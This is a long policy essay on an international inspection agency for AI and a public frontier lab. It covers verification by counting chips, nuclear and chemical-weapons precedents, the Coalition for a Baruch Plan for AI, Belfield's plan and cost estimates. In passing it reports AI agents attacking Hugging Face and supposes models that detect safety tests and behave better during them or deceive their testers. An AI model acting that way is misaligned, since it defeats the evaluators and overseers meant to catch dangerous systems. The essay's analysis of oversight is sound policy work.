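Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because inspectors can count them, frontier developers need many of them, and few companies can make them. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks an agency could track the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars. Tracking the largest hundred would be much harder, and the largest thousand harder still.

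Counting chips would do little to stop someone from using a stolen model. Training needs an enormous data centre, but a thief who copied the weights could skip that step and run the model on far fewer chips, perhaps rented from several cloud providers. Brundage would have inspectors check that nobody was smuggling weights out on portable drives, but an agency that discovered a theft afterwards could not recover every copy.

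Open models create the same problem without anyone committing a crime. An agency might know who trained a model but not who was using it or whether they had removed its safeguards. It would have to act before the model was released, and it could not determine whether release was safe by counting chips.

As training methods improved, MAGIC's limit would have to fall and inspectors would have more sites to visit. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 320,000 H100 chips three months to train would take 10,000 chips the same time five years later, few enough to fit in many more data centres.

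Even at a declared site, inspectors could miss the most important change. Brundage gives the example of a company that disables a safety feature because it slows an effort to automate AI research. Counting OpenAI's chips perfectly in July 2026 would not have revealed that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. To detect either event, the agency would need access to software and to records of what the models were doing. Companies will guard these more closely than the number of chips they own.

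The agency would also need people who could understand what they saw. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, whereas checking what an AI system can do requires comparable capability. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI systems acting as auditors could help provide that capability, though he says nobody knows for which risks this would work. An AI auditor built from the same kind of model as the system it checks might also share the weakness it was supposed to find.

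Governments could allow for these limits when they choose what to agree on. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some international agreements on AI, but expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. A limit on very large training runs is better suited to inspection than a promise about how people will use a model.

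### What happened in Iran, Syria and Russia

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) covers how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with states that other governments accused of breaking the rules. According to the paper, whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors found a violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which badly weakened the agreement.

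In that sequence, detection and enforcement supported each other for a time. The inspectors gave governments a common set of facts, and the sanctions gave Iran a reason to negotiate. But the agency could not keep the United States in the deal.

Events since Wasil wrote have been much less encouraging. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Brundage argued that the war showed an institution with access and credibility could not resolve the conflict by itself, because few people doubted the IAEA's main findings and yet "bombs are still falling". Inspectors also could not settle the "last mile" question of whether Iran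 had decided to build a weapon, on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed.

Brundage thinks the war might have been avoidable if the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had survived. The deal was meant to keep Iran's breakout time, the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one, at about a year, which left room for diplomacy. He warns that breakout time for AI could be hours or even minutes for some changes, though the most dangerous activities might take months.

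The attacks also destroyed much of the agency's ability to detect violations. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In November 2026, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had put some of its declared material to other uses, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported. Remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding, but Grossi told the Security Council that nothing could replace access, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. If governments bombed a data centre to enforce an AI treaty, they might also lose track of the chips and models that survived.

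The IAEA's Board finally referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with Russia and China opposed. In October, both countries voted against putting the matter on the Council's agenda. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that after the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. The IAEA used the same procedure both times. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" because of the likely vetoes.

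Enforcement against Syria ran into the same obstacle. The OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" of a member within 12 hours of giving notice, a stronger power than any of the 2026 AI proposals clearly includes. In 2021 it found Syria in violation of the chemical weapons treaty and suspended some of the country's privileges. Russia then blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, and the OPCW could not impose serious penalties itself.

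The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. As of that November, according to Wasil, the OPCW had carried out no official investigation. Without confirmation from international inspectors, governments had to decide whether to trust an accusation from one of Russia's main rivals. An American charge against a Chinese AI lab, or a Chinese charge against an American one, would raise the same doubt.

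Insiders can also expose secret programmes, as they first did in both Iran and the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors revealed it, according to Wasil and colleagues' *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the study behind his article. Protecting whistleblowers could be especially valuable for AI, because an engineer may know about a disabled safeguard that no inspector would find.

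### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the comparison with nuclear governance in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, and a country that cannot get them cannot build a bomb. AI is general-purpose software that developers increasingly design for mass use, so Afina and Lewis think it would be difficult or impossible to contain. They also argue that governments had a reason to accept nuclear controls because they feared nuclear war after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while there was no hard evidence that AI posed an existential risk.

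*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that although a trained model may be intangible, making a frontier model is a tangible process that requires hugely expensive equipment and energy. The IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became intrusive later. An AI agency could grow in the same way, although governments may not have decades to work out the rules for AI.

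Both sides are partly right, because inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a huge training run but very little chance of finding every copy of the model it produces. The objection about evidence is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because the Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents could cause serious harm outside a test. But the attack did not show that AI threatens human survival, and governments that doubt that it does will be reluctant to accept inspections as intrusive as nuclear inspections.

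Afina and Lewis would rather learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. For AI, this would mean releasing products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. Like Hassabis's plan, this would let a regulator keep a product off its country's market without asking the Security Council, but it would not cover models that companies didn't release. They also suggest an international body to gather evidence, similar to the UN's climate panel. Like the IAEA, this body would leave enforcement to others.

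Their criticism is therefore more about detection than enforcement. A different model might make inspections easier to design, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that any AI version of the IAEA would also depend on states' consent.

### What could an agency achieve if it could only detect and report?

Such an agency could still reassure governments that want to keep an agreement but fear that their rivals are cheating. Brundage suggests auditing everyone with very large amounts of compute against minimum safety and security standards. If both the United States and China accepted the audits, each would have less reason to abandon precautions because of a rumour about the other. Each could also respond to a confirmed breach by resuming work it had paused, without waiting for a United Nations vote.

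The agency's reports could also trigger penalties that states had agreed in advance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that nuclear export controls are run by states and groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that controls on compute would also require states to coordinate. Countries that make chips or chip-making machines could agree to stop sales to any developer that refused inspection, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their decision.

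How much this achieved would depend on timing. A run on 300,000 H100s, as in the earlier example, would take 96 days to pass Forethought's limit. If inspectors visited every month and recognised the run, governments would have at least 66 days to negotiate or apply pressure before it passed the limit. They would not have that time if the violation were a change to a model's safeguards that took a few minutes.

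For sudden failures, the agency would be more useful as an investigator. If it had a right to a company's records, it could produce accounts like METR's of the Hugging Face attack without relying on the company's cooperation, and could warn governments whose own experts had never seen the model.

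## Should one organisation run both the lab and the agency?

An agency that can only detect and report violations needs some other way to make states obey. If the same organisation also ran a public lab, it could share the lab's technology only with states that kept the rules. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and technology entrepreneur, has proposed the fullest plan of this kind.

### Three agencies under one treaty

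Guerreschi runs the Trustless Computing Association, a non-profit in Geneva that promotes secure and democratically governed computer systems. In July 2024 it convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which the founding groups announced that September. The association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* sets out a plan to recruit campaign groups first and states later. The coalition began with six groups and soon had ten, including PauseAI and the World Federalist Movement.

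Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* describes a treaty organisation with three parts. An AI Safety Agency would set and enforce standards worldwide. The Global Public Benefit AI Lab would develop safe AI, and the coalition's estimates of its cost range from $15 billion to several hundred billion. An IT Security Agency would certify the computer systems that the other two relied on. Guerreschi had already spent years promoting a certification body for diplomatic communications, and the IT Security Agency would be that body under a new name. Its purpose is sensible, because an attacker who could alter inspection records or tamper with the controls on a model could defeat the Safety Agency and the lab without breaking into either.

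Member states would control the lab, and AI companies would join as partners. Companies would contribute staff and some of their inventions, and could still develop and sell their own products within safety limits.

The organisation would publish the source code of nearly all its critical software and have a varied group of experts check it for security flaws. It would also have to prove that the code running on its servers matched the published code, which ordinary open-source licences don't require. Selected delegates from member states and independent researchers would examine in confidence any components too dangerous to publish, such as the weights of a very capable model. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* calls this "translucent" oversight. It resembles the way a parliamentary committee reviews a country's intelligence services. But such committees depend heavily on what the organisation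 they oversee chooses to show them, and some of the lab's reviewers would represent governments that shared its profits.

### A constitutional convention for AI

The coalition wanted to avoid ordinary treaty negotiations, in which a few powerful governments can block everyone else. Its model was the convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787. A varied group of countries would call an assembly to draft a charter, and any country could join at any stage. Members would have to review the charter at regular intervals.

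The first seven states and the first seven AI labs would receive temporary economic advantages and extra influence over decisions, and would agree on the assembly's initial rules. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* expected votes to depend at first on population and GDP. If the assembly gave the two measures equal weight and every country joined, China would have roughly 17% of the votes and the United States about 15%, so neither could block a majority decision alone.

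The advantages of joining early are meant to stop governments from waiting to see who else joins. They may also cause trouble later, because seven mostly small countries could write the rules for an organisation that has to attract the United States and China.

The comparison with 1787 has a more basic weakness. Before the convention, a single American state could veto any change to the national constitution. The new constitution took effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it, so a holdout could no longer stop the others. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790 and gave in when Congress threatened to cut off its trade. Other countries could hardly treat the United States or China like Rhode Island. The original Baruch Plan had plenty of votes but failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it.

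The coalition rejected the more obvious alternative, an agreement led by the United States and its allies. It argued that controls on dangerous AI would need almost universal compliance, and that such an alliance would leave too much power with a few states and companies. Those are good reasons to include China and poorer countries in the organisation, but they don't explain how to get the United States and China to join.

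### From seven states to one president

In 2024 the Trustless Computing Association aimed to sign up three to seven states by December and at least 15 by November 2025. It planned a founding summit in Geneva for November 2024, which Guerreschi later moved to spring 2025. The coalition's 2026 updates list ten member organisations but no member states.

The association claimed interest from governments. It reported consultations in Geneva with the UN missions of four African and South American states, which together had 120 million people and sovereign wealth funds worth $130 billion. It also reported a formal letter of interest from the ambassador of a large regional organisation, preliminary interest from two EU members, and early discussions with three of the top five AI labs. It did not name any of them, and none of the sovereign wealth money was on offer. No government has publicly committed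 to the proposed body, though governments are willing to join other new AI bodies. 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

The coalition has since reversed its strategy. In January 2025, Guerreschi wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that nobody could rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, because other states would then refuse to obey its strict bans. By early 2026, Guerreschi believed the outcome was "all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so Guerreschi decided the task was to persuade Trump.

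The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI calls this a "major strategic pivot" away from approaching states. It has written a 356-page memo that profiles people who might influence the president, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV, and tailors arguments to each. In October 2025 it toured Silicon Valley and Washington, and by its own count made more than 85 contacts, 23 of them officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It held a first round table in Washington in September 2026, then turned the series into private consultations on what a US-China treaty should contain. It now reports "working channels" to four of the twelve people it considers most important, though this is still far from changing the president's policy.

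The coalition had hoped to influence a meeting between Trump and Xi in April 2026. The visit took place from 13 to 15 May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits it with making the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced in September fall far short of a binding treaty, but they show that the two governments will talk about AI, which is part of what Guerreschi predicted.

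The coalition no longer promotes the public lab. Guerreschi's appeal in early 2026 and the coalition's fundraising updates from that year mention neither the lab nor the safety agency. The treaty might still create both, since the coalition keeps the Baruch Plan's name. But the coalition's stated aims have changed, and a lab is now harder to include. In 2024 the association accepted that the new organisation might one day decide to relax its rules on human control, or even to release a superintelligence deliberately. In 2026 Guerreschi wrote that a treaty would be good only if it reliably prevented superintelligence. To fit that aim, a frontier AI lab would have to stop well short of what its rivals were trying to build.

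### Belfield's separate institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the same jobs to separate bodies. His plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* begins with national laws. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run, assess the risks, and eventually need approval to start the run and to release the model.

An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries applied them. It would also help countries use AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would ban members from exporting large numbers of advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards.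 The threat of losing access to chips would remain effective for years, because chips become outdated too quickly for a country to stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI through a public-private partnership. Belfield compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies contributed money and received access according to their tier. The United States would make the final decisions, while the other members could object or leave. The partnership would start with one pilot model. If that went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, until the remaining frontier developers had good reason to join. The partnership could then come close to being an exclusive lab without a law banning competitors.

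| | Coalition's 2024 plan | Belfield's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds frontier AI | A lab inside the treaty organisation | A US-led partnership of allies and companies |
| Who inspects | A safety agency inside the same organisation | A separate international agency |
| Who has the final say over the builder | Member states | The US government |
| Main reason to join | A share of the lab's technology and income | Access to advanced chips |
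| China's place | Invited on the same terms as other states | Outside the partnership, and probably outside the agency at first |

Belfield's proposal formally separates the builder (the partnership) from the inspector (the agency). The agency could oversee the partnership and monitor the transfer of its models to licensed organisations in member countries, as the IAEA monitors shipments of reactor fuel. But an inspector also needs some independence from the builder's most powerful member, and the United States would lead the partnership, design most of the chips, and be the most powerful member of the agency. If inspectors found that the partnership had broken the rules, the agreed penalty would be to stop selling chips to the United States, and it is hard to imagine its allies doing that.

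### What would joining them achieve?

Inspectors have to understand what a frontier developer is doing, and they could learn a lot by working alongside one. For this reason, the Baruch Plan would have let its nuclear authority do research. If engineers at a public lab found that a model could recognise a safety test and behave better during it, they could warn inspectors in the same organisation that afternoon, while a separate agency might not hear about it for months.

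However, the lab and the agency could share expertise without having the same owner. Staff could move between them on temporary postings, and the British and American AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to explore exchanging personnel. The agency could also do its own research, using open models and whatever access companies allowed.

The stronger argument for a joint organisation is that it could act on its own findings. Losing access to one of the world's best AI systems might hurt a government much more than the IAEA's penalties do, and the organisation could cut off that access without asking the Security Council. This would work only if the lab's models were hard to replace, which depends on whether a public lab can keep up with private AI companies. The organisation would also have to be willing to lose a customer. If a large member that provided a fifth of the lab's income broke the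 rules, cutting it off would also damage the lab's budget.

The same financial pressure would affect the agency's judgement of the lab. Suppose the lab has spent two years and several billion dollars on a model that member states are waiting to use, and the agency's testers find that the model sometimes deceives them. Recommending a delay would upset the governments that pay the testers' salaries. A private company faces this conflict too, but an outside regulator can overrule it. Under the 2024 plan, the lab would earn some of its income by issuing compliance certificates, and another part of the same organisation would decide what counted as compliance.

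Companies that stayed independent would have a different complaint, because the people inspecting their models would work for a competitor. They might reasonably fear that their methods would reach the lab, or that the agency would judge them more harshly than it judged the lab. Companies have blocked inspections even when the inspectors would not have worked for a competitor. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield notes. The coalition proposes to address the independent companies' concerns by making them partners in the lab, which helps only with those that agree to join.

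A joint organisation would also be poorly placed to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Its lab would be one of the few groups able to build it, and would employ many of the people best qualified to advise on the risks.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has tried combining these roles. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear weapons and research programmes. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

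The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental reactor, later called Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that there was not yet enough evidence that it could run safely there. The commission badly wanted private companies to build reactors, so it issued the construction permit anyway, expecting engineers to solve the problems before the reactor started. It also refused at first to publish the advisers' report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

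In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped having its regulators report to the manager who ran its development programmes. The same commissioners still directed both groups, and critics were not satisfied. At long hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission's own laboratories publicly questioned whether its safety rules were good enough. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety, and a separate agency took over research, development and weapons.

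This history is evidence against the idea that an internal wall between the lab and the agency would be enough. It also weakens the argument from shared expertise, because Congress gave the new regulator its own research office, which could check the industry's claims without belonging to the body that promoted reactors. But the split did not solve everything, because a regulator can be too close to an industry without owning any of it. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator, four years after it opened.

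The AEC's weapons plants are a closer parallel to a public lab than the private reactors it licensed, because the commission owned the plants. It also largely regulated their safety itself. The 1974 reform left that arrangement mostly in place, and the government is still cleaning up radioactive waste at sites such as Hanford in Washington state. Secrecy and the pressure of the arms race also contributed to the contamination, and a lab that guarded frontier models during a race with rival countries would face both.

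Congress could break up the AEC when it lost confidence in the commission, but a worldwide organisation would have no parliament above it. The coalition's regular charter reviews might serve the same purpose, but member states that profited from the lab would have to vote to give it a stricter inspector.

The IAEA is only a partial precedent for combining the lab and the agency. It both promotes and polices nuclear technology, and governments mostly trust its findings, but it does not sell reactors, so a harsh inspection report does not hurt its own sales. Belfield would give his agency a similar dual role, in which it would help countries gain access to AI while others built the models. An agency could probably promote AI without losing its credibility, but owning a frontier lab would put that credibility at much greater risk.

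### Which should come first?

A separate lab and agency would not have to start together, and some campaigners for an AI inspection agency think that work on a lab would delay the agency. They expect governments to fund one more developer trying to catch up, which would do little about the lack of enforcement that worries them most. They would support a lab if the leading companies paused and merged their work in it, which could make a real difference, but they don't expect the companies to agree. They want governments to agree first on limits for all developers, and then create an agency to verify compliance.

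The objection that one project would distract from the other depends on the two competing for the same ministers and money. They haven't obviously done so in Europe, where Finland and Germany both supported September's call for an international institution and became founders of EFAI in December. The projects may compete more for the attention of campaigners, who have few staff and can ask a head of government for only so many things. The concern is stronger if politicians present a lab as their response to AI risk and then feel less pressure to regulate.

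States have set up inspectorates both before and after agreeing limits on weapons, so history doesn't settle which should come first. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that states built nuclear controls through separate agreements: they adopted the IAEA's statute in 1956, the NPT came into force in 1970, and the START arms-reduction treaty followed in 1991. The IAEA was therefore set up well before the NPT, the main treaty it now verifies. For chemical weapons, states agreed a ban in 1993 and set up the inspectorate four years later.

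Those who want to build the lab before the agency reply that states need a reason to join. An agency would subject them to inspections and restrictions, while a lab would give them technology, income and less dependence on American or Chinese companies. The Trustless Computing Association therefore wanted to start on its lab before either superpower had joined, and expected the lab to give the founders more bargaining power.

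This argument is right about incentives, but the lab could reward members only after they had paid for it and it had produced something good. Belfield's incentive is already available, because companies make advanced chips today and a handful of allied countries control the supply. He admits that countries outside that group may resent the arrangement, as many resent the NPT's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. China would probably object too, although the agreement would offer it a way to regain access to chips that American export controls now deny it.

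The agency itself could also offer help. President Eisenhower proposed an international bank of nuclear material, but the negotiations instead produced the IAEA, which offered technical assistance to members that wanted nuclear power. An AI agency could similarly train testers, fund computing for public services, or negotiate cheaper access to companies' models, without training a frontier model.

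If the lab would train frontier models, it makes more sense to start with the agency. National institutes already test models, so the agency could begin by agreeing on common tests and comparing results while the lab was still buying chips. The agency would need this head start because a frontier lab would need outside inspectors from its first large training run, and agreeing on inspection rules can take years. Belfield notes that the IAEA settled its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened. A lab that only did safety research on open models could start sooner, because it would have no dangerous model of its own to inspect.

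## What would the lab and the agency cost?

Published cost estimates for new AI bodies range from about $5 million a year to several hundred billion dollars in total, mainly because they cover very different things. A safety lab that worked on open models would cost far less than one that trained its own models, and it would start sooner.

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) gives the widest range of costs. Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard, reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what AI bodies with similar functions would cost. The cheapest would only assess the scientific evidence on AI. He also mentions proposals with total budgets above $100 billion, but does not name them. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) estimates the cost of another cheap option,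 a small institute that would study how states and companies behave and would not need access to their models.

| Source | Date | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* | 2024 | At least $15 billion | Initial investment | A frontier lab, with no breakdown |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | About the end of 2024 | "Several hundred billion dollars" | Not stated | The same lab, with no breakdown |
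| Juijn and colleagues | September 2024 | €30–35 billion | Three years | Chips, networks, buildings, energy, staff and running costs |
| Earlier proposals cited by Juijn and colleagues | By September 2024 | €25–110 billion | Not stated | Large European AI projects |
| Largest proposals cited by Curl | By October 2024 | More than $100 billion | Not stated | An international AI organisation |
| Curl, joint research | October 2024 | $1–10 billion | One year | A shared research programme |
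| Curl, enforcing standards | October 2024 | $50–500 million | One year | A body similar to the IAEA |
| Curl, building scientific consensus | October 2024 | $5–50 million | One year | A body similar to the UN's climate panel |
| Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, cited by Wallsten | 2025 | €35 billion | Not stated | A lab with 3,000 staff |
| Wallsten | March 2026 | About $12 million | One year | About 14 scholars |

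The estimate by Juijn and colleagues is the only frontier-lab estimate detailed enough to check. Its total of €31.5 billion consists of €13 billion for 200,000 GB200 units at €65,000 each, €5 billion for networks, €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. Their stated assumptions give about €5.6 billion for networks and €0.9 billion for energy, but the differences roughly cancel out.

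Hardware and buildings make up 78% of the total cost, and halving every salary would reduce it by only 7%. Juijn and colleagues argue that if the lab failed, it could recover most of its infrastructure spending by renting out its computers. That is reasonable for the buildings and power connections, but the chips, which are the largest item, lose value quickly.

The Centre's figure also hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although the Centre itself estimates that frontier costs grow 3.5-fold each year. Cheaper hardware may partly explain this. To the extent that it doesn't, the same money would have bought a lab further from the frontier.

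### How large are these sums?

The lab that Juijn and colleagues designed would cost an average of €10.5 billion a year. CERN spent CHF 1.4 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), so the new lab would cost more than seven times as much, treating a Swiss franc as equal to a euro. CERN asks Germany, its largest contributor, for CHF 252 million in 2026. If the new lab's members divided its costs in the same proportions as CERN's, Germany would owe about €2.1 billion a year.

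The existing bodies most like the proposed safety agency have smaller budgets. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The IAEA's total resources come to €759 million, but that includes activities it has yet to find money for. In Britain, DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, but did not give the period the money would cover.

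The coalition compares its lab to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that an international partnership is building in France, and puts ITER's total cost at $20 billion. Other estimates vary widely, partly because ITER's members supply many components themselves instead of paying cash. By the coalition's figure, starting the lab alone would cost three-quarters as much as all of ITER.

Large technology companies spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which total $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, an average of more than the coalition's $15 billion each week. A public lab would not have to match that total, since it would compete with only part of the companies' work.

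### Would $15 billion have to grow five to ten times a year?

The coalition's 2024 plan assumed that the cost of training frontier models would grow by 500–1,000% a year. It concluded that the lab's funding would have to grow fivefold to tenfold each year to stay at the frontier, unless someone invented much more efficient AI. At that rate, $15 billion in the first year would become $75–150 billion in the second and $375 billion to $1.5 trillion in the third.

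The table compares this with two slower rates. The lowest is the average growth in the four companies' capital spending from 2024 to 2026, based on Fitzgerald's figures.

| Growth each year | Basis | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Four companies' capital spending | $15 billion | $26 billion | $44 billion |
| 3.5 times | The Centre's estimate for frontier development | $15 billion | $53 billion | $184 billion |
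| 5 times | The coalition's lower rate | $15 billion | $75 billion | $375 billion |
| 10 times | The coalition's higher rate | $15 billion | $150 billion | $1,500 billion |

Recent spending does not support the coalition's assumption. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, slightly less than three times as much. At the coalition's rates, the lab's budget would have grown by a factor of 25 to 100 over the same two years. By 2026 the lab would have needed at least half, and possibly twice, the four companies' total investment.

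Capital spending is an imperfect test because a company can move existing chips from serving customers to training models. This lets training costs rise faster than total investment for a while, as the Centre's estimate implies. A single company's spending can also grow faster than the group's. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. This planned increase is slightly more than threefold, well short of fivefold.

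Faster growth would also be hard to pay for. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left from their operations after paying for their investments. A year later, they were $45.2 billion short. Supply is also a limit. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

Even allowing for the coalition's error, its lab would be expensive. If spending grew 3.5-fold each year, the first three years would cost about $250 billion. If it grew fivefold, they would cost $465 billion. The coalition may have reached its later figure of several hundred billion dollars in a similar way, but it has not published a calculation. It also expected the lab to support itself within three to four years. At the coalition's own growth rates, the lab would have to earn at least $375 billion a year by the third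 year.

### A rough budget for a safety agency

None of the 2026 proposals for an agency included a detailed budget. The estimate below is for an agency that tests frontier models before release, investigates incidents, and inspects the world's 100 largest data centres every month. The unit costs come from existing bodies and from Juijn and colleagues' plan, with pounds converted at €1.15 and Swiss francs at €1.

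| Item | Assumptions | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model testers | 150 people at €500,000 each | €75 million |
| Standards and incident staff | 100 people at €213,000 each | €21 million |
| Testing compute | 1,000 GB200 units at €122,500 each, including networks and buildings; a four-year life; €4 million a year for energy and upkeep | €35 million |
| Secure facilities | Two sites at €115 million each, with the cost spread over ten years; running costs of 10% of the building cost | €46 million |
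| Inspections | 100 data centres, 12 visits each, four inspectors for two days per visit; 9,600 inspector-days at €12,200 | €117 million |
| Administration | 22% of the total | €81 million |
| **Total (estimate)** | | **About €375 million** |

The number of testers is a judgement based on Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT. Their cost matches the high average in Juijn and colleagues' plan, because the agency would recruit from the companies it tested. Other specialists cost what CERN pays on average for staff in its scientific programmes. The compute budget is close to the $30 million a year that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI spends on research computing, according to Curl.

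The inspection figure is the least reliable. The IAEA does not appear to publish a cost per inspection, so the figure is based on its verification budget divided by the roughly 14,000 days its inspectors spent in the field in 2025. It covers salaries, equipment and analysis as well as travel. Inspecting AI would not require laboratories for uranium samples, but the inspectors might need higher pay and would have to develop many of their methods from scratch.

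The closest comparison for the cost of secure facilities is the £100 million that Britain will spend on a new AI Biosecurity Lab. techUK's *Budget Bytes* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in model credits and access. The agency's budget assumes that developers will provide models for testing free of charge, and would have to be considerably larger if they did not.

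The estimate may also include too few incident staff. Britain alone has set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The estimate also leaves out a headquarters, technical help for poorer countries, and a cash reserve. A reserve would matter because members do not always pay on time. In a statement on the IAEA's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that nearly a third of that year's assessed contributions, €124.2 million, was still unpaid.

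The total depends most on how many sites inspectors visit. With the other assumptions unchanged, an agency that visited only the ten largest data centres would cost about €240 million a year, and one that visited the largest thousand would cost about €1.7 billion. Using ten times as much compute for testing would add more than €300 million. Paying the testers CERN's average pay would save only about €55 million.

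The agency would cost about €375 million, slightly less than the IAEA's regular budget and near the top of Curl's range for enforcing standards. Curl doubts that money would be the main obstacle. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control much of the supply of AI hardware, and he asks why they would give authority to an international body when they can set standards and export controls themselves.

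### Why the mandate matters most

Without inspections, the same agency would cost about €225 million a year, roughly three times what Britain planned to spend on its institute in 2025/26. Inspecting 100 data centres would raise the cost by about two-thirds. Testing and inspecting would therefore cost broadly similar amounts, unless the agency had to visit many hundreds of sites.

A lab that only researched safety would also cost an amount in this range. Curl points out that researchers studying AI risks often need only enough compute to test and adjust existing models. As a rough estimate, 300 researchers at €500,000 each, with the same compute as the agency, would cost about €185 million a year, excluding administration.

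Because it would train frontier models, Juijn and colleagues' lab would cost more than 50 times as much as that safety lab, and its budget would have to keep rising to stay close to the companies. An exclusive lab might face less pressure to increase spending because it would have no legal rivals, but Forethought's version would forgo that saving at first because it would start with unusually large training runs.

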